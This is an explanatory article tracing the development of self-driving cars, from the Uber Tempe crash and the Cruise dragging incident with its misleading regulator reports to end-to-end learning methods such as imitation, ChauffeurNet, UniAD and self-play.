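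| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

### Why the car didn't brake

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg walked roughly 30 feet across the road in those 5.6 seconds, and a straight line through her positions would have led into the car's lane. Each time the software reclassified her, it was left with a single position, from which it could not calculate her movement.

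The design also made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. Avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software's limit of 7 meters per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity. In such emergencies, Uber's software delayed braking for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and so that the driver could take over. But it didn't alert the driver when the delay began.

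Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently, a reasonable worry given the phantom obstacles that had troubled the DARPA robots. But after the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision altogether. It couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

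Hard braking could have helped even if the car had still hit her. If the car had braked at 7 meters per second squared from the start of the emergency, with the braking force building up as quickly as Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be too optimistic, but the system Uber disabled would probably have saved her.

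### The safety driver and the company

That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down toward where she had put it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. In a later test at the site, a police officer in the same car could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away, nearly ten seconds' drive at 45 mph. The officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for, but an attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. The road looks much darker in the car's video than it did to investigators.

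The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. Google had found in 2012 that people stop watching the road when the software usually works, and Uber had made it harder for its drivers to keep watching. Until fall 2017, a second employee rode in the passenger seat to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver had already driven the same loop 73 times.

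Uber's managers could check recordings from a camera that faced the driver, but they rarely did. In the eleven months to February 2018, the recordings they checked showed 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained half of them and fired the rest. The company had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety.

Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Uber could have believed from those figures alone that other drivers were its main problem.

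Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had put a second person back in the car, removed the braking delay and made the Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own. It had also changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changed, and to account for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her and stopped in time.

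The simulation doesn't show that the cars had become safe, because it is much easier to fix software for a crash that has already happened than for the next one. But none of these changes required a scientific advance. Developers expect experimental software to misclassify things, which is why they test it with a safety driver. The crash is therefore stronger evidence about how Uber ran its tests than about what self-driving technology could do in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

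### Waymo opens near Phoenix

Waymo was testing in the same suburbs. In December 2018 it launched a paid ride service there, Waymo One, for a few hundred people who had already been trying its cars. A safety driver still sat at the wheel. In August 2018 there had been reports of the cars struggling to turn corners and merge into heavy traffic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo to open its driverless ride-hailing service to the public in Arizona* (2020).

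Waymo removed the safety drivers gradually. From summer 2019 it gave some driverless rides to a few hundred selected customers, who had to sign nondisclosure agreements, as Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reported. In 2020 these made up 5 to 10 percent of its rides, according to Waymo (2020). The pandemic halted the service that March. When it reopened on October 8, any existing customer could order a car with nobody at the wheel, bring friends and post videos. Waymo admitted new customers over the following weeks.

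This was the first driverless taxi service open to the public, and it was a deployment rather than a demonstration. It covered about 50 square miles, a smaller area than Waymo had served with safety drivers. The streets were mostly wide, dry and suburban, which made them easy by the standards of city driving. The fleet had more than 300 minivans, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*.

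The jump in the driverless share of rides, from at most 10 percent to all of them, also makes the technical progress look more sudden than it was. Waymo didn't want passengers to share a cabin with a safety driver until it had installed barriers between the rows of seats, so for the first few weeks it could offer only driverless rides. It planned to bring safety drivers back for some trips as it expanded the service area.

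### Why San Francisco took longer

Two changes together probably account for the drop in Waymo's miles per disengagement in 2021. Waymo had begun testing in San Francisco, which has steep hills, dense traffic and far more pedestrians and cyclists than the Phoenix suburbs. It had also switched from the Chrysler minivan to an electric Jaguar with new sensors, and had to test the new combination.

The two states also had very different rules. In Arizona, a company that wanted to run cars without a driver had to send the transportation department a written statement that the cars met certain conditions, and the department had no process for checking it. In California, Waymo needed permits from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services.

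Waymo nevertheless began giving the San Francisco public driverless rides in late 2022. That December, Waymo (2022) announced a large expansion of the areas open to the public there and in Phoenix, where its cars now also ran between downtown and an airport train station. But it couldn't charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until the commission approved this in August 2023, and it kept a waiting list until June 2024. The technology was therefore ready for a limited public service well before the dates people usually give for San Francisco. It is harder to say how ready it was for a large one, because Waymo was still adding cars and streets while it waited.

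### Companies that sold or closed

Few companies could afford such a slow approach. Several gave up between 2020 and 2022, including the trucking firm Starsky Robotics, whose founder partly blamed the limits of machine learning.

| Company | Date | What happened | Money | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoox | June 2020 | Amazon bought it and continued the project | A reported $1.2 billion, against a valuation of $3.2 billion in 2018 | Amazon wanted to help it launch a ride service |
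| Uber's self-driving unit | December 2020 | Aurora, a self-driving company, took it over | Uber also invested $400 million, and received 26 percent of Aurora | Uber wanted to become profitable and concentrate on rides and deliveries |
| Lyft's self-driving unit | April 2021 | A Toyota subsidiary bought it | $550 million | The sale would save Lyft $100 million a year |
| Argo AI | October 2022 | Its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, closed it | Ford wrote off $2.7 billion | Ford thought profits were too far off, and Argo had found no new investors |

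Uber and Lyft were both losing money, and they could buy rides from whichever company succeeded in building self-driving cars. They had less reason than Waymo to keep paying for research, so their exits are weak evidence that the technology couldn't work.

Argo's closure is more surprising because its cars were improving. Five months earlier, it had begun driving in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel, though only with its own employees as passengers. But Ford moved its money to driver assistance, which it could sell on ordinary cars right away. By late 2022, Waymo and Cruise had come closest among US companies to a large robotaxi service, and each had a very rich parent company.

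### Cruise expands

GM bought control of Cruise in 2016 for $581 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Unlike Waymo, Cruise concentrated on San Francisco from the start. It began driverless rides there in September 2021 and started charging in June 2022, a year before Waymo could. At first it charged only for night rides in part of the city.

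Cruise expanded quickly, and its cars sometimes stopped in the road, blocking traffic and emergency vehicles. City officials complained, but in August 2023 the utilities commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The next day a line of stalled Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach neighborhood. A week after the decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

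These incidents were less serious than the Tempe crash, and Cruise cars had not yet injured a pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the cars' interference with emergency crews had already shown that Cruise removed its safety drivers too soon. It seems right at least that Cruise expanded too fast, since stalled cars cause far more trouble in a fleet of hundreds.

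### The collision of October 2, 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

While the pedestrian was in its lane, the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. Koopman notes that speeding up may still have broken a California rule about taking care near crosswalks, and it left less time to deal with a surprise. Later that month NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved near pedestrians, partly because of two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

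The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph. Almost two seconds earlier, the Cruise car's software had predicted that their paths would cross, but it hadn't accounted for a possible collision between them. She tumbled over the Nissan and landed about 21 feet in front of the Cruise car. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It detected that something was in the road and sent a brake command a quarter of a second before impact, so the car was still traveling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

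In January 2024 Cruise (2024) released two investigations of the collision that it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, when the Cruise car was nearly 80 feet from the point of impact. Even with a half-second delay before braking hard, it could have stopped in about 25 feet.

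Koopman points to a later passage in which Exponent wrote that braking at the moment she landed would also have avoided hitting her. That would have left much less margin. A car at 18.4 mph needs about 13 feet to stop on a good surface, which leaves a third of a second for the software and brakes to respond. Exponent is probably right that most human drivers would have hit her as well, but Cruise had promised better reactions than an ordinary driver's.

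### How the car came to drag her

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit and where. The front of the car hid most of the woman from the lidar, which detected only her raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a collision with the side of the car, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

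The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had no reason to move. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software didn't recognize that the car was in an acceptable place to stop. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman underneath it 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them. Her body's resistance made the wheels turn at different speeds, and the software treated this as a fault and stopped the car. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

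Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The software's clearest failure that night was that it did not interpret the situation correctly, rather than that it reacted too slowly. The car had recently detected a person a few feet away, lost track of her, and hit something, and a human driver would easily have connected those facts.

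It was also a design failure, because the car could have waited for remote assistance instead of pulling over. Staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging her. There were reasons to pull over, since the SAE standard's example of a Level 4 car does so when something goes wrong, and critics had attacked Cruise for blocking streets. But Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after any collision, even if it holds up traffic.

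Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless units and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about 5 million miles, so its testing was unlikely to reveal a fault that rare. But at the estimated rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did by early 2026, would have such a collision once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

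### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's executives spent the first night trying to correct news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m. an employee posted in the company's chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before that day's meetings with regulators. Cruise still told reporters that its car had stopped immediately after hitting her, and kept showing them a video that ended before the dragging.

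In the meetings, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud to NHTSA or the DMV. The employee showing the video to NHTSA had a bad internet connection, paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed it. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered the full version playing, one agreed with the DMV, and a check of the computer couldn't establish which version had played.

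Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and didn't interview the regulators, so its view of the meetings deserves some caution. A bad connection can't explain why Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA both left out the dragging. Senior staff had approved a draft of the one-day report that didn't mention it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

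The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, mainly on the grounds that the cars weren't safe enough for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24 percent of its staff. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were making inquiries by January, according to Fortune (2024).

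Koopman thinks Cruise had to shut down mainly because of its poor disclosure rather than the crash. This is plausible because the software fault could be fixed quickly, while a regulator that relies on a company's account of its own crashes has little other evidence once it stops trusting that account. But the crash mattered too, because Cruise would have had no dragging to leave out if the car had stayed still.

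### GM stops paying

GM's executives said for more than a year that Cruise's robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024). Cruise resumed testing in 2024 with safety drivers. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving cars for private owners.

GM (2024) said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition. It had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*, and expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year. GM didn't mention the crash, but its reasons are compatible with the crash having played a part. Cruise had spent a year without passengers, while Waymo was winning customers in the city where Cruise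 had once been ahead.

California made both Cruise and Waymo wait for permits, and Silicon UK puts some of the blame for Cruise's slow progress on "regulatory red tape". But the state had approved Cruise's expansion over the city's objections less than two months before the collision, and Waymo kept its permits under the same two agencies.

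## From separate modules to end-to-end learning

In both the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, one part of the software had information that another part needed but didn't use. Uber's software threw away Herzberg's earlier positions, and Cruise's post-collision rule didn't account for the pedestrian the car had just been tracking.

Failures like these are an argument for end-to-end systems, in which engineers train the driving software as a whole, from sensor data to a planned path or control commands. The idea is older than the DARPA races, and Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve all now use some version of it. Large driverless services arrived at about the same time, but the timing doesn't by itself show that end-to-end learning ended the delay.

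### What a chain of modules loses

In a modular system, the perception stage usually reduces each moving object to a three-dimensional box with a type, a position and a speed. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that later stages can't recover anything the box leaves out. For example, a cyclist coming up behind a parked van may glance over her shoulder before she swings out, and the box omits the glance even though the camera recorded it. Engineers could add fields for where she is looking, her hand signals and whether she is wobbling, but the list would never be complete. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

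Modules also rarely pass on the uncertainty in their outputs, as *Joint Perception and Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes. Suppose a detector assigns a 40 percent probability that a shape between two parked cars is a child, but reports only objects with a probability of at least 50 percent. Even a 10 percent chance of a child would justify slowing down, but the planner receives an empty road. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would produce many false reports of children. No single threshold is right, because an emergency stop is much more disruptive than easing off the accelerator and should require a higher probability.

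Engineers also tend to give each module its own goal. A perception team may score its module on the share of objects it detects, which gives a parked car far behind the same weight as a pedestrian about to step off the curb. The score can then rise even if the car drives no better. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists such mismatched objectives among the weaknesses of modular systems.

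Modular systems also usually predict what other drivers will do before planning the car's own path, although those drivers respond to what the car does. If the system predicts that drivers on a busy freeway will hold their speed, the planner may never find a gap to merge into, leaving the car waiting at the end of the ramp.

Engineers can patch each of these problems with another rule, but the rules accumulate and begin to interfere with one another. Stanford's Junior needed 13 driving modes in 2007 for a closed course without pedestrians or traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early collections of specialized modules as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale.

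A modular system can still use learned models rather than handwritten rules. Waymo's early software had one learned model for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The dispute between modular and end-to-end approaches is mostly about whether engineers design the connections between the parts or the system learns them in training.

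### Learning to steer from examples

ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University and described in 1989, was a small neural network that took in a coarse camera image and laser distance readings and put out a steering direction. It had almost no hand-designed connections. Pomerleau reports in *ALVINN* that half an hour of training produced roughly the driving accuracy that colleagues had needed months of programming to reach, though their system drove twice as fast.

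A later version learned directly from a person's driving. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the network would never have been shown how to return there. Pomerleau therefore used a computer to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, and paired each shifted image with the steering that would bring the van back. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he reported that after about five minutes of training, the network could drive on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

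The chipmaker NVIDIA revived the approach in 2016 with a much larger network and far more data (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). Cameras on either side of the center one supplied real off-center views, and a computer generated the rest. The network learned to detect road edges without labels for them, because detecting them helped it predict the driver's steering.

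| System | Input | Output | Training data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALVINN, 1989 | 30 × 32 camera image, 8 × 32 laser readings | One of 45 steering directions | 1,200 simulated road images | 400 meters of wooded path at about 1 mph |
| Later ALVINN | 30 × 32 camera image | One of 30 steering directions, with interpolation | About five minutes of human driving | Up to half a mile at up to 20 mph |
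| NVIDIA, 2016 | Image from one camera | Steering curvature | About 72 hours of human driving | Steered by itself about 98 percent of the time on a typical local drive |

The 98 percent figure leaves out lane changes and turns from one road to another, and a separate system controlled the speed. The NVIDIA team counted each human intervention in simulation as six seconds of lost autonomy, so 98 percent means one intervention every five minutes. By 2020 the system had made great progress, but only at steering along highways. The best version averaged about 310 highway miles between takeovers, using one camera and no maps, lidar or radar, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

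These networks could also be fragile. Before a public show in Las Vegas, NVIDIA trained its car on the demonstration course in the rain. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and when workers changed the fences and banners around the track, it failed to stay in its lane. Training on new recordings fixed both problems within days, but a taxi service can't retrain its cars every time the surroundings change.

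Imitation also has difficulty when there are two good choices. ALVINN sometimes wavered between the two branches of a fork in the road. NVIDIA's network learned by minimizing the squared difference between its steering and the human's. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the steering that minimizes this error points straight at the obstacle. NVIDIA avoided such cases by training only on recordings in which the driver stayed in one lane. Later systems output probabilities for several possible paths.

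### Why copying a good driver can fail

An imitation learner trains on the situations its human teacher got into, but once it drives, its own steering determines what it sees next. If it drifts 30 centimeters toward the edge of the lane, its next error is likely to be bigger, because good drivers seldom drift that far and the recordings contain few examples of how to correct it. NVIDIA's engineers saw this happen to a small test robot, which followed a path for a few tens of meters and then wandered off. The robot had learned to correct a sideways shift but not a wrong heading, and adding rotated images to the training data solved the problem.

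Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the system makes a mistake at any one step, measured in the situations that the human driver encounters. Over a drive of T steps, the expected number of additional mistakes can be as high as

T²ε

The reason is easiest to see in the worst case, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out: one mistake leaves the car lost for the rest of the drive. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore

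Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. When mistakes are rare this is roughly εT²/2, which is within the bound and grows with the square of the drive's length.

Suppose a car makes one decision a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong.

| Length of drive | Expected bad seconds if the car recovers at once | Expected bad seconds if it never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 0.006 | 0.18 |
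| 10 minutes | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1 hour | 0.36 | 577 |

When the drive lengthens from one minute to ten, the middle column rises tenfold and the right-hand column almost a hundredfold. The right-hand column then grows more slowly, because the car can't be lost for longer than the drive lasts. The 577 seconds are an average over all hour-long drives. About 70 percent of them are perfect, and the others go wrong partway through and stay wrong. A test that checked each second separately against a recording of human driving would give both cars the same score, 99.99 percent.

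Real driving lies between the two columns, since a car can usually recover from a small mistake if it has learned how. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to teach it:

1. Train the system on human driving.
2. Let it drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask a human expert what to do in each of them.
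4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

If a good driver can always recover from a mistake within u extra steps, the expected damage falls to about uTε, where ε now refers to the situations the system itself gets into. With u at three seconds and the same error rate, an hour's drive would include about one second of bad driving. The method worked in a racing video game, but it is awkward on public roads because someone has to let the car make mistakes.

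*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that quadratic growth isn't inevitable even for plain imitation. A suitable training method keeps the growth proportional to the drive's length if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner can represent that behavior and uses one set of rules throughout the drive. Human drivers don't meet the first condition, since the same person may pass a cyclist one day and hang back the next. With such variable experts, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable in the worst case, though not when mistakes are easy enough to recover from. The theory therefore gives developers a reason to teach recovery, a need Pomerleau had already identified by thinking about a van on a path.

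### Teaching a car with mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network to imitate human drivers using about 60 days of continuous driving, 20 times as much as NVIDIA had used. The network only planned the car's path. Separate perception software gave it a map-like view from above, 80 meters on a side, that showed lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the route, and boxes representing other road users. The network produced ten points for the car to pass through over the next two seconds, and a conventional controller steered the car along them.

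Imitation alone wasn't enough. On narrow streets, the simulated car got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. The network could also learn misleading shortcuts from the data. One of its inputs was the car's recent motion, and in the recordings a car approaching a stop sign is already slowing down. A network can therefore learn to stop in response to the slowing rather than the sign, so it never begins to slow when it drives by itself. The team countered this by hiding the past motion in half of the training examples.

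The bigger change was to add invented mistakes to the training data. The team took a recorded drive, moved the car by up to half a meter, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these paths ran into other cars or off the road, which was useful because the human recordings contained no collisions. The training penalized the network whenever its predicted position overlapped another object or left the road. In a random half of the examples, the team switched off the reward for copying the human, so that only the penalties and similar terms counted.

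The researchers compared versions of the network in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started out of position as it approached a curve, plain imitation never recovered and the full version always did. With a parked car in the way, plain imitation crashed about half the time and the full version 10 percent of the time, partly because the starting speed in some variations made a crash unavoidable. But the full version wasn't better behind a slow car, where it was sometimes too aggressive in passing and grazed the edge of the road.

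The network then drove a real car, handling stop signs and turns. Bansal and colleagues still judged it "not yet fully competitive" with conventional planning software, and thought that rare and highly interactive situations would need practice in simulation. Another group that included Waymo researchers tested that idea in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), which combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning. In easy scenarios that the recordings covered well, imitation alone already worked. The combination helped most in the hardest scenarios, where it cut failures by more than 38 percent compared with imitation alone, though most of the failures remained.

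### High scores for planners that barely look

ChauffeurNet also showed that a common way of testing such systems can give a worse system a better score. In an open-loop test, researchers compare a system's planned path with what a human driver did in a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the scene. The plain imitation network came closer to the human path than the full version did in an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, but it kept hitting parked vehicles in closed-loop tests.

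The problem returned when academic researchers began to train whole driving systems. The best-known example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). Its separate parts track objects, map the lanes, predict how others will move, predict which spaces they will occupy, and plan a path. The parts exchange learned lists of numbers, which *SpaRC-AD* (2025) describes as a shared interface for all the tasks. During training, an error in the plan sends corrections back through every part, so the tracking part can learn to keep whatever helps the planner. This addressed the main complaint about modules while keeping them, and the parts still produce objects and lanes that a person can inspect.

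Its planned positions on nuScenes, a public set of short recordings from Boston and Singapore, were on average 1.03 meters from where the human driver went, compared with 2.11 meters for an earlier camera-based system. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues tested how much such a score depends on seeing the road. They gave a simple network the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration, but no camera images, and it scored about as well as the best planners that used cameras.

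This is possible because the car goes straight ahead in about three-quarters of the nuScenes data, and a car traveling at 30 mph will almost certainly be about 40 meters farther on in three seconds. A planner that continues the current motion therefore gets a low average error, even though it would drive through a red light. The test didn't measure whether a planner used information about its surroundings, so the finding doesn't show that UniAD ignored the road.

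Closed-loop tests are better, but they need a realistic simulator. In its 2026 article, Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to what you do.

### More data and larger models

Many researchers hoped that driving would improve with scale as language models had. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested this in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), using 500,000 hours of driving, almost 350 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. Their models predicted the movements of the car and of other road users together. The prediction error fell along a power law as computing grew, so each tenfold increase in computing cut the part of the error that scaling can remove by about the same proportion. To make the best use of more computing, the model had to grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. With 100 times as much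 computing, for example, the model should be roughly 16 times larger and the dataset 6 times larger.

They also found that closed-loop driving improved with scale. Open-loop error can therefore track progress within one family of models, even though it misranks models of different kinds. But a power law means diminishing returns, and nobody has shown how much a given reduction in prediction error lowers the number of crashes per million miles.

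The most publicized change came in version 12 of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which reached customers in early 2024. According to the company, a network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code for city streets. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference in 2025 that the old approach had failed because "codifying human values was really difficult", Understanding AI reports. For example, it is hard to write a rule for how far to cross a yellow line to give a cyclist more room. Versions 13 and 14 kept the end-to-end design, and all three were Level 2 products. Tesla hasn't published a controlled comparison of the old and new designs. More training data and faster computers may account for some of the improvement that drivers noticed.

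Waymo's researchers tried something similar in 2024 with EMMA, a model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Slides by Waymo researcher Vanhoucke in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* show that EMMA took in camera images, a command such as "turn left", and a description of the car's recent motion. It output the points the car should pass through next, and could also list objects and parts of the road. Because Gemini had learned from a wide range of text and images, EMMA could interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic around a wreck, better than traditional modules. But it needed a lot of computing power and was poor at judging exactly where things were. EMMA was a research prototype, and its good scores on nuScenes came from open-loop tests.

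The design that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes for its commercial cars keeps EMMA's strengths and works around its weaknesses. It has three main parts:

- A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned descriptions of them, and handles emergencies such as a child running out from behind a parked car.
- A slower part, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this part can suggest turning around.
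- A third part takes in the results of both, predicts what others will do, and proposes a path.

In Waymo's system, as in UniAD, training corrections flow back through the whole network. The system also produces explicit objects and road features, which the simulator and the safety checks use. Waymo trains very large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, because the large ones are too slow to run in a car.

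Waymo uses the same underlying model to simulate driving. It calls this a world model, a network that has learned how scenes look and change. The model can change the weather in a recorded street scene and generate matching camera and lidar data. Waymo trains its driving software in these simulations by reinforcement learning. Another model, the "critic", searches recordings of real drives for poor behavior, and Waymo uses these cases to generate better alternatives for training. The company says its driverless cars have driven far more miles than its human drivers ever recorded, so the software increasingly learns from its own driving. This addresses the problem that Ross and Bagnell identified, because the training data now include situations that the system's own driving creates. However, this account comes from Waymo itself and omits how much each part contributes.

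Wayve has focused on driving with a single large network since 2017. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this with the classical approach of splitting driving into parts and mostly engineering them by hand. The company argues that its network adapts more easily to new places, and took its cars to 500 cities in 2025. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) concludes from Wayve's account that the company's model can work without local data in cities similar to those it trained on, but needs local recordings where traffic is very different.

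NVIDIA has also returned to the field with Alpamayo-R1, a model it published in 2025. Before it outputs a path, the model writes a short explanation of what is happening and why the car should act. NVIDIA reported that the model's planning was up to 12 percent more accurate in difficult cases than that of a version that output only the path, and that it responded in 99 milliseconds in a test car. The explanations may also help engineers find errors, though a plausible explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how the model chose the path.

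### Practicing without human examples

Recordings of human driving are expensive and contain few emergencies. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving system without any such recordings. Copies of the system drove together in a simulator and learned by trial and error to reach their destinations, covering 1.6 billion kilometers in total. The trained system beat the previous best on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

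That figure is extraordinary, but the simulator gave the system the other cars' positions. The result suggests that practice can largely solve the planning part of driving when perception works and other drivers behave like those in the simulator, neither of which is guaranteed on real streets.

Wang and colleagues used self-play to study expansion into new cities. They first trained a system to imitate drivers in Boston, then tested it on nine-second scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in only 42 percent of them. The team then built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, and filled it with copies of the Boston system. The system earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Another term discouraged it from straying too far from what it had learned in Boston, which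 kept it from reaching its goals by driving in strange ways.

| System, tested in Singapore | Scenes in which it reached the goal |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42 percent |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers, 3,200 recordings | 55 percent |
| Boston imitation plus self-play on Singapore's map | 87 to 94 percent |

Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36 percent of scenes to 0.9 percent, and failures with collisions fell from 3.9 percent to 0.7 percent. Practicing on Boston's map instead of the local one helped much less. A model trained by self-play without imitation reached the goal almost every time but drove less like a person.

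The comparison with local imitation is slightly biased toward self-play, since 3,200 nine-second recordings come to only eight hours of driving. A collision in 0.7 percent of nine-second scenes works out to about one every 21 minutes, so the system is far from ready for public roads. Like Apple's simulator, this one left out perception, and a map doesn't show local customs such as when drivers let others in. Wang and colleagues present the method as a cheap way to adapt a system before the usual testing. If it works as well with commercial software, it could shorten the preparation for a new city, though a company would still need to show that its cars were safe there.

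### The dispute over verification

Both camps agree that modules are easier to inspect. Elluswamy said Tesla had used them because "it was so much easier to debug". If a modular car runs a red light, engineers can check whether it failed to detect the light or detected it and planned badly. Uber's software had stored a classification and a predicted path for every moment, which let investigators reconstruct the Tempe crash precisely. A network that turned images directly into steering would have left them the video, the steering commands, and a huge number of internal values with no obvious meaning.

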